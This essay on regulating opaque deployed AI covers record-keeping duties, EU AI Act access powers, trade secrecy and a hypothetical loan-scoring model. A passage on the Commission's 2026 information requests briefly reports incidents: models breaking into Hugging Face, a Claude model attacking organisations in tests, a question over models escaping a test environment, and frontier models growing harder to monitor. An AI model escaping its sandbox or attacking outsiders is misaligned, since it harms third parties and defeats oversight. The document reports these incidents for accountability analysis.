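# Monitoring deployed AI systems when companies control access to them

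## How AI companies stay opaque and what monitoring has to overcome

AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, which job applicants get an interview and what sentence some defendants receive. Companies own most of these systems and know far more about them than the people affected or the authorities that enforce the law. Outsiders cannot tell how a system works or behaves, a problem called opacity. Monitoring is the effort to reduce opacity once a system is in use by demanding records, testing the system, watching it over time, collecting reports of failures and punishing companies that break the rules. Supervisors of banks, aircraft, nuclear plants and factories have long done similar work, but AI adds some difficulties of its own.

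The usual classification of sources of opacity comes from Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which examines credit scoring, spam filters and similar ranking mechanisms. It lists deliberate secrecy by companies or states, observers' lack of technical knowledge, and opacity that comes from machine-learning algorithms themselves. Training and hiring can address the lack of knowledge. Companies' control over access now matters at least as much as these three sources, because a company decides who may test its system, on what terms, and often what they may publish afterwards.

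### Secrecy, complexity and control over access

Deliberate secrecy is the simplest of the three. In 2005 North Carolina required makers of electronic voting machines to place their source code in escrow with an agent approved by the state's Board of Elections. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts how Diebold Election Systems fought the rule in a series of court battles, then left the state rather than comply. A competent programmer could presumably have read the code. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is similar. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), any reviewer with statistical training could assess its reasoning if given access. The barrier is the developer's claim to trade secrecy, the legal protection for commercially valuable secrets, and forced disclosure would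 remove most of that barrier.

Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products, also withhold a lot of information. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton score them each year on 100 transparency indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives 13 companies a mean score of 41, down 17 points in a year. The mean fell partly because the researchers made several indicators harder and added four companies with low scores. Without those four, it is about 50. But companies also cooperated less, with 30 per cent of those contacted agreeing to submit a transparency report, compared with 74 per cent the year before. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), plausibly suggests that several large developers have middling scores because they want to avoid the bottom of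 the table but have little incentive to approach the top.

Two of the newcomers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored 32 and 26 although they publish their models' weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what a model does. The second source of opacity is technical complexity. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that even full access to the weights may not reveal why a model produced a particular output, because each output depends on a vast number of them at once. The model also draws its outputs from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. Some techniques produce explanations after the fact, but the paper considers them legally fragile and open to manipulation.

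The developer may be in no better position. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers shared the uncertainty. The parallel is loose, because METR was studying the pace of research, not the inside of a model. But the case shows that an inspector can gain access to confidential evidence and still not know what it means.

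Measurement helps auditors deal with complexity. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating auditing as a statistical problem. An auditor states a property that the system must keep, such as a limit on the gap between two groups, and continually estimates how likely it is that the system violates it. This doesn't require understanding the weights, but it does require data, and companies control access to that data.

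Most outsiders have only black-box access: they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Even this can breach a website's terms of service, though a US court took the view in *Sandvig v. Sessions* that a bot crawling a site may break the terms without committing an "access" violation, provided that its creator is allowed to read the site anyway. Deeper access requires the company's consent. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers grant it through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

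In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with negotiations that autumn, that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators at work. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details,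 and that evaluators may disclose when the cuts are large.

The newest arrangement also depends on the companies' consent. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

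A remedy for one kind of opacity does little to fix the others. Publishing the code would answer most questions about COMPAS, but for a large neural network it would provide only a description of the network's structure and a file of weights that nobody can read as reasons. A good explanation of one refused loan doesn't give a regulator the logs of the ten thousand other decisions in which a pattern might show. An inspector with full access to the servers may get a complete record and still not know why the model behaved as it did. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) therefore distinguishes three terms. Transparency means that information about a system is available, explainability means that people can understand how it works, and auditability means that it can be independently evaluated. A system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, as long as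 documents, data and logs exist and someone independent can get access to them.

### Why checks before release are not enough

Tests before release catch some faults, and catching them early matters because harm spreads while a company prepares a fix, and a live system leaves no time for full retraining. But monitoring has to continue after release, because the provider adjusts the model, engineers change the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

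The world that supplies a system's inputs also changes. Vadlamani and colleagues point to shifts in the data, users who alter their behaviour in response to the system's outputs, and uses that nobody planned. Their example of an unplanned use is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse within a day of its launch in 2016. They also note that a model usually works within a chain of data collection, other models and human decisions, so a benchmark score for the model does not cover faults elsewhere in the chain. Competition makes these problems worse by rewarding the company that releases first.

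The US standards institute, NIST, reached a similar view after three workshops with practitioners. Because AI systems vary and behave unpredictably, it considers monitoring after deployment crucial if people are to adopt them with confidence. Its report, NIST (2026), records repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor these systems, which suggests that practice is still immature.

### Who sees what: the case of a lender

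Opacity is a relation between a person and a system (*Deep opacity and AI*, 2025), so the same model can be transparent to one party and opaque to another. In a hypothetical case, a lender buys a loan-approval model from a software company. The software company is the provider, which develops the model and puts it on the market. The lender is the deployer, which uses the model in its own work. The model gives each applicant a score, the lender sets a cut-off, and loan officers may overrule the result.

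| Actor | What it usually sees | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Code, weights, training data, its own test results | How the lender applies the score, and who later repaid |
| Deployer (the lender) | Applications, scores, decisions, repayments | Training data, weights, versions the provider discarded |
| Affected person (the applicant) | Their own application and the answer | Everybody else's |
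| Auditor | Documents and controlled tests, as far as the contract allows | Whatever the contract leaves out |
| Regulator | Documents and logs it demands, sometimes the model's internals | Whatever nobody recorded, or it did not know to ask for |

Some of these gaps exist only because someone chose to withhold information, as when a lender doesn't tell applicants the cut-off. *Deep opacity and AI* calls this kind of ignorance "shallow" because it results from a decision by the party in power. Other gaps have deeper causes, and no actor in the table can fill all of them alone. Applicants see the least of the model, but they may still be the first to notice that something is wrong.

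Suppose now that a regulator wants to know whether the lender treats two groups of applicants alike. It can start with black-box tests, sending in pairs of invented applications that differ only in some marker of group membership. Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, regard such probing as sufficient for some purposes, but it shows only that a system discriminates. How the discrimination arises, and where to intervene, are questions for which the regulator has to open the box. Source code may be a distraction at that point, because in a machine-learning system the data and the training choices do most of the work. The regulator would need to learn:

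1. which measure of equal treatment applies;
2. which version of the model scored each application, and what cut-off was in force that day;
3. the inputs, score, final decision and later repayment for each applicant, along with the applicant's group or a sound estimate of it;
4. what data the provider trained the model on, and whether any input, such as a postcode, stands in for group membership;
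5. how often loan officers overruled the model, and in whose favour;
6. what the provider's own tests showed, including tests of versions it discarded, and who chose the version on sale;
7. what complaints reached either company, and what each changed as a result.

Companies sometimes say they do not have this kind of information. Cohen and colleagues propose letting an agency order companies to produce it, for instance by running experiments on their own systems.

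The first item is probably the hardest, though it looks like a formality. When the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, it found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. The developer answered that the tool was calibrated, meaning a given score indicated the same risk in either group. The two sides used different measures of fairness, and an audit cannot settle which one the law should use.

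The same thing can happen to the lender. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 700 in group A and 500 in group B would repay a loan. In both groups, the model approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 10 per cent of those who would not, so its error rates are identical. Yet it approves 660 people from group A (630 + 30) and 500 from group B (450 + 50). Group B's approval rate is about 76 per cent of group A's, which fails the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from employment law that flags any group whose selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest. The lender can correctly say that it approves good borrowers at the same rate in both groups, while a critic can correctly say that the groups' overall approval rates differ. In practice, the regulator would not have these figures, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

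### The monitoring cycle

These enquiries are part of a cycle. The provider keeps logs and technical documentation on the system's design, data, testing and changes. An auditor or regulator inspects the system and checks the records against it. Between inspections, the provider continues to monitor the system. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act provides for this "post-market monitoring" of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. If there is a serious incident, Article 73 calls for a report to the authorities. The provider then corrects the fault and records the correction for the next inspector to check. Penalties give providers a reason to complete each step.

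Continuing observation looks like the weak stage. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) covers 480 failures from a public database of AI incidents. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them, and journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the other 456. That 95 per cent share is surely too high as an estimate for all failures, because faults that companies find and fix quietly never appear in the database. Among failures that became public, though, outsiders detected nearly all of them, despite having the poorest view of the systems.

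### Depth against secrecy

Giving outside inspectors more access lets them conclude more, but it also gives them more of the company's confidential information. In the lender's case, black-box tests might establish a gap between the groups while exposing almost nothing. To explain the gap, the inspector needs the training data and perhaps the weights, which are what a competitor would most like to have. Brundage and colleagues accept both points and propose assurance levels, grades of confidence that rise as an auditor sees more and takes less on trust. They also point out that companies already open sensitive files to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

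Secrets can escape when a company gives an inspector access and again when the inspector publishes, and a company may allow broad access but restrict publication. METR's work at Anthropic roughly followed this pattern. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the material labs most want to protect can overlap with the material that bears on a model's risk. METR did secure the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings relied on that material, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust, though they cannot check the redacted evidence themselves.

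## Records a regulator can demand and how it demands them

Most enquiries into an AI system start with documents. Reading them costs less than testing a live model and exposes fewer secrets, and without them an inspector would hardly know what to test. But a regulator can only demand records that exist, so the law has to make companies keep them, often years before anyone asks for them, and then hand them over.

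### What a useful file contains

Which records an agency should demand depends on the kind of system. Cohen and colleagues think an agency might simply demand all the code when programmers wrote every rule by hand, as in probabilistic genotyping software, which links genetic traces from a crime scene to a person. For a machine-learning model, they ask for the weights, the data, the training settings, the tests, and the company's records of models it trained but never released. If a provider trained twelve versions of a loan model and sold the most accurate one, a regulator might learn from the records of the other eleven that one was slightly less accurate but had a much smaller gap between groups.

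The paper also lists internal emails, product guidelines, staff training materials and the measures managers use to judge employees. An agency may need these because they show how the company weighed competing aims and who could overrule whom. Technology companies often have no reliable organisation chart, so the paper proposes requiring them to keep an up-to-date "accountability graph", a map of how work passes between teams and when one team's decision overrides another's.

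For the hypothetical lender, which buys its loan-approval model from a software company, the file would look roughly like this:

| Record | In the lender's case | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Design choices | Why the model predicts default rather than late payment, and why it uses postcodes | Provider |
| Data sources | Which past loans the provider trained on, from which lenders and years | Provider |
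| Test results | Error rates and approval rates by group, for released and discarded versions | Provider |
| Version history | What each update changed and when it went live; every change of cut-off | Provider for the model, lender for the cut-off |
| Operating logs | Inputs, score, model version, cut-off, time and any override, for each application | Lender |
| Internal policies | When loan officers may overrule the score, and whether their bonuses depend on approvals | Lender |
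| Internal communications | Messages about releasing a version or moving the cut-off | Both |

These records are much more useful when they can be linked. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant in March and she complains in September. The log gives her score, the cut-off and the model's version number. The regulator can use the version number to find the matching test report, which may show that the gap between groups had grown since the previous report. The regulator can then look for the messages in which somebody approved the release anyway. If the log lacks a version number, the regulator may have accurate documents but no way to tell which describe the model used in her case. Here the software company has to give the lender the version number, so whether anyone can reconstruct the decision may depend on the contract between them.

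US agencies already had some of the necessary powers when Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could require the companies it supervised to generate, keep and hand over certain records. The Federal Trade Commission could order a company to answer written questions about its business without having an enforcement case in mind. Cohen and colleagues want every agency that deals with digital businesses to have such powers, along with the right to demand data in a format it can use.

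### What full reproducibility would require

Full reproducibility is the most demanding category in the Georgetown paper. A company would keep snapshots of the data, code and operating environment that are complete enough for an agency to repeat the model's training, testing and deployment, or to get exactly the same output from the same input.

The second is far cheaper. The lender and its supplier would have to store every version of the model, the software that prepares each application for scoring, the cut-off in force and the application as it arrived. Credit models tend to be small, so the challenge is mostly to keep these records consistently. An agency could then rerun the March application with only the postcode changed and see whether the result differed.

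A large language model's answers are harder to reproduce. The model picks its words partly at random, so the company must also save the random seed, the number that determines those picks. Even with the same seed, tiny rounding differences can change the answer when the model runs on different chips or handles a different number of requests at once. Repeating the training would cost about as much as the original run.

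Cohen and colleagues concede that full reproducibility may need tools that do not exist yet, would consume storage, labour and computing power, and could rule out some engineering methods. They would reserve it for systems whose mistakes could be dire, such as voting machines and power grids, and for companies that have already cheated a regulator. That limit seems right for reproducing the training run, but the ability to replay individual decisions would suit many ordinary systems, including the lender's.

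### The EU route for high-risk systems

EU law requires companies to document much of this list. Under Article 11 of the AI Act, a provider must write technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and keep it up to date. An annex lists the required contents, including the system's design and main design choices, the origin of its training data, signed and dated test reports, known limitations, later changes and the plan for post-market monitoring. The annex does not include internal emails or staff incentives.

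Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can later identify risks and major modifications. For most systems, the provider decides which events to record for this purpose. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years but the logs for only six months, unless other law requires longer. A borrower may default three years after the lender approves the loan, and logs kept for six months would be gone by then. Banks, however, must keep their logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

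A national market surveillance authority enforces these duties. For a regulated lender this is normally the financial supervisor, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, which incorporates the 2026 amendments. A member state may name another authority if it ensures coordination. The authority gets access in two stages:

1. The provider must give full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authority needs them for its task. The authority may work through a remote connection, subject to security safeguards.
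2. The provider must give access to the source code only if the authority makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system conforms to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it must have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient.

Source code thus gets more protection than training data. That would be a serious obstacle with older software, but it matters less for a machine-learning system. Access to weights is less clear because Article 74 does not mention them. A supervisor that wanted them would have to argue that they are part of the documentation or the code, or rely on the EU's general product-surveillance regulation, which lets authorities demand relevant documents and data in any form.

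The lender's supplier may have built its system on another company's general-purpose model and have no documents about that model's inner workings. *Article 75* lets a national authority that therefore cannot get them from the supplier ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, for information that helps establish whether the high-risk system breaks the law.

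### The EU route for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the records that providers of general-purpose models must keep: technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", because it is very capable or has a large effect on the EU market, its provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

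The AI Office can begin with an informal "structured dialogue" with a company. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, the Commission may then formally request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, the information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for the answers. The Commission can also request information for its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, if the panel shows that it needs the information for its work.

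*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office can do this when the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. It can also do this to investigate systemic risk across the EU, and in that case the Act does not require it to try documents first. The scientific panel can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

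The Act says only that the Commission may request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access may extend to the weights, to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to inspecting and changing the system's state while it runs. It may include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds so that a company can't comply by offering access too slow for serious testing. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

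On paper, the AI Office can see far more of a general-purpose model than a bank supervisor can see of a loan model. It can also order access to the model without first showing that every less intrusive method has failed, which the supervisor must do to get source code.

### Which duties bind now

The two routes also have different timetables. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and simplified documentation for smaller companies. The main high-risk duties had been due six days after that date.

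| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation and other duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's powers to demand records from these providers, evaluate their models and fine them | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in credit and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
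| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that bans on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, became enforceable in August 2026, as did a duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

Because of the postponement, Article 74 has little practical force for the lender until December 2027. The supervisor cannot test the loan model against requirements that do not yet apply, and the software company need not have written the file yet. Until then, the supervisor has to rely on banking, consumer and data-protection law. National authorities may also need the extra time. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026),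 an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models, which include evaluating a model before release and restricting access to the market. The Commission began with its mildest power, requesting information. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, the AI Office sent providers its first formal demands, titled "Simple request for information".

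The AI Office's first requests for information were less simple than the title suggests, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), had found the Office very cooperative before August. After that, it expected companies to have already worked out whether their models posed systemic risk, drafted the documentation and appointed a representative. It asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions.

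Most of the known recipients had to answer questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said these companies had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal enquiries. The Commission asked only some developers of the most advanced models about security, because it had been in close contact with others for months. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

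Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) linked the requests to a series of incidents that summer. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. The copyright requests clearly had another purpose. But the incidents raised the pressure, and on 11 September a Commission spokesman pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

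dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. If that account is right, the power to compel answers mattered even with companies that were cooperating.

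The Commission asked the companies further questions in November, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Although the incidents had been public for months, the Commission still had to ask how many there had been. It also asked where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Finally, it requested information on reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

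By 6 December, fifteen weeks after its first requests for information, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that it was preparing investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

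The AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's scope affects access to records as well as liability, because Article 91 covers only documents that the Act requires and information that the Commission needs to assess compliance. If the Act does not cover internal testing, a company could presumably refuse to hand over its test logs.

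### Filing in China and publication in California

The EU lets companies keep most of the file until someone asks for it, while China requires them to submit part of it to the state routinely. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. They submit the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. If the papers are complete, the regulator issues a filing number within 30 working days. Providers must also report changes within ten working days. Later rules extended the duty to synthetic media and generative AI.

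The self-assessment goes to the state, and the public sees only a short description. The advantage over the EU design is that the regulator gets a running list of the systems in use, so it can learn that an algorithm exists without first suspecting a problem. But a filing describes a system in general terms and contains no record of individual decisions. The filing requirement also applies to services whose influence on public opinion matters to the authorities, so a private lender's credit model would probably fall outside it.

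California relies more on publication. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role.

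The law also requires the developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the Office in writing. They are exempt from the state's public-records law. The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets and security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

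SB 53 expressly covers models that a company uses internally, while lawyers dispute how far the EU Act covers them. But SB 53 requires a summary where the Commission could request the underlying documents, and it gives no agency the right to examine the model that Article 92 gives the Commission. A lender's scoring model is far too small for SB 53 to cover.

### The company writes the file

In all three systems, the regulator starts from the company's own description of itself. In an open letter to EU leaders, reported by Uuk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results. The same complaint applies to the Chinese self-assessment and the Californian summary.

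Lying is perhaps a smaller danger than the subtler process Cohen and colleagues describe, since an employee or a leaked document can expose a company that lies. A legislature sets a broad aim, and the company translates it into detailed internal rules that may reflect its own preferences. Staff then follow the rules as a checklist, and auditors may treat compliance with the checklist as compliance with the law. The software company in the lender's case could decide that "fair" means equal error rates, test only for that, and report the results truthfully. The regulator would receive a complete and accurate record of those tests but no information about approval rates.

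Article 91's ban on incomplete answers helps only if the Commission has another way to learn what is missing. If a company never ran a test, its paperwork will not reveal the omission. Regulators therefore have good reason to value records that people made while doing their jobs over reports written for the regulator. An engineer's message about a worrying result, or an automatic log entry made at the moment of decision, is harder to shape in advance, although companies that expect such demands learn to word their emails carefully.

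A regulator can also check one holder's records against another's. The lender's logs show how the model treated real applicants, and the supervisor can compare them with the tests on which the software company based its claims. The developer of a general-purpose model often runs the service itself, so it may hold both the test results and the logs. In that case, the AI Office has no other holder's records to compare them with and would have to test the model.

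## When a company may claim trade secrecy, and against whom

Companies often respond to demands for records by claiming that the records contain trade secrets. Even if they do, a company may have no grounds to refuse, because the strength of the claim depends on who requests the records.

### What counts as a trade secret

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret (Margoni and King, 2026, *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*). The main US federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, sets a similar test. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it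 and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Both laws allow a rival to discover the secret independently or by taking apart a product it has bought.

A company therefore has to point to something specific. Margoni and King report that courts in several EU countries reject claims as vague as "all company information". They doubt that the huge collections of web text used to train many models qualify, since anyone in the field could gather much of the same material. The instructions a developer uses to select its data are more likely to qualify, as are private collections such as annotated medical images. Unpublished weights probably qualify too. But the legal scholar Tanya Aplin, whom Margoni and King cite, thinks trade secrets law presupposes information that humans generated, which would leave some doubt about weights because a training algorithm sets them.

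In the hypothetical lender's case, the software company could plausibly claim trade secrecy over the weights and the way it prepares the data, and the lender could claim it over its cut-off. Neither could claim it over the applicant's own income and payment history.

The definition also covers some information that a company merely finds embarrassing. Suppose the software company's tests show that its model approves far fewer people from one group. Few people know this, the company guards it, and the result arguably has commercial value as a secret because customers would leave if they found out. The Directive deals with such cases through exceptions for disclosure that EU or national law requires or allows, and for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

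### The public, the affected person and the authority

Both definitions allow other people to know the secret. The software company tells its engineers, gives the lender some details under contract and might open its files to a prospective buyer. The secret remains protected because each of them has promised to keep it. The law protects an advantage over competitors, so the danger of disclosure depends on who learns the secret.

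| Audience | What it needs to know in the lender's case | Main danger to the secret |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether such models treat people fairly in general | Competitors read whatever the company publishes |
| The affected person | Why the lender refused her, and what she could contest | She may pass the details on |
| An authority bound to confidentiality | Whether the model breaks the law, and how | A leak, a theft or a later release to others |

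Once a rival has read how the software company built its model, no court can undo the disclosure, so the company has a good reason to keep that file from the public. Whether it should also be able to withhold information from the applicant is less clear. She doesn't sell credit models, but she could post what she learns, and a competitor could collect explanations from thousands of applicants and use them to approximate the model. Exact thresholds would also help people game the score.

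Withholding the file from the public was justified because a rival could copy it. Showing it to a financial supervisor does not lead to that harm, because the supervisor doesn't sell credit models and the law can punish its staff for disclosing the file. The company needs a different argument to refuse the supervisor access, for example that the supervisor's computers are insecure or that its inspectors may later work for a competitor. Those risks are real, but they mostly support conditions on access, such as limits on who may see the file and a duty to delete it afterwards. They would justify refusing to hand over a copy only if a theft would be disastrous and the authority could not prevent one. The weights of a frontier model might meet that test, but inspectors can examine them on the company's own machines without taking a copy.

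Companies have another motive for refusing, which is that the authority might find a violation. Trade secrets law gives them no protection against that.

US law also distinguishes collecting a trade secret from disclosing it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that the government could make pesticide companies submit test data as a condition of selling their products. But it held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential. A federal official who discloses trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime.

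The EU's AI Act similarly separates audiences for general-purpose models. The AI Office can demand the technical documentation, while the public gets only a summary of the training content. Margoni and King think the Commission's template for that summary leaves providers too much discretion, because it lets them describe many sources in general terms. The scheme leaves out people affected by a decision, who have to rely mainly on data protection law.

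### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract costing ten euros a month with a customer whom the court papers call CK. It refused because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that CK was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to this information when a company makes automated decisions about them. The company replied but withheld some information. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, it claimed its calculation logic and exact data sources as trade secrets. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, it relied on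 an Austrian provision that excluded access where this would compromise someone's business secret.

The Austrian Federal Administrative Court sided with the authority. But Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing further when CK tried to enforce the ruling, according to Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025). CK then challenged the enforcement authority before an administrative court in Vienna, which referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

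On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the company must tell the person which of their personal data it used and explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. For profiling such as credit scoring, it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the outcome.

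The company need not give the person the algorithm or describe every step of the calculation. Sending only a complex formula would break the rule, because most people could not understand it. Since the person has no right to the formula, the company cannot use the common excuses that it is secret or complicated to avoid explaining a decision.

The lender might comply by telling a refused applicant that it used her income, length of employment, postcode and two missed payments, and that she would have passed without the missed payments. It could keep the weights secret. The CJEU held in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it, so the lender's scoring may still count as one even if its loan officers can overrule the model.

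The ruling also requires a company that believes even this explanation would reveal a trade secret to submit the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot give secrecy priority as a rule, so Austria could not apply its provision that way.

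The CJEU took the decision on Dun & Bradstreet's trade secrecy claim away from the company, but it did not find the claim false or order the company to give CK its secrets. Crowell & Moring's *Europe’s Highest Court Compels Disclosure of Automated Decision-Making “Procedures and Principles”* (2025) points out that the person will want to see the submitted material in order to argue about it. Civil courts are used to managing this practical difficulty, but data protection authorities may find it harder.

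### Loomis and the Houston teachers

US courts usually treat the problem as a question of due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure when the state takes someone's liberty or property. They have reached different results.

Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had consulted a score from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending whose developer kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), the court reasoned that Loomis could see and dispute the score, that he could check the answers and criminal record used to produce it, and that earlier studies had found the tool reasonably accurate. The court required future reports to carry a written warning that the method is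 proprietary, that the scores rest on group data and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

That warning undermines the reasoning, because if nobody had tested COMPAS in Wisconsin, studies from elsewhere could not show that it was accurate for Loomis. Checking the inputs would have revealed a wrong conviction date but not a badly chosen weight.

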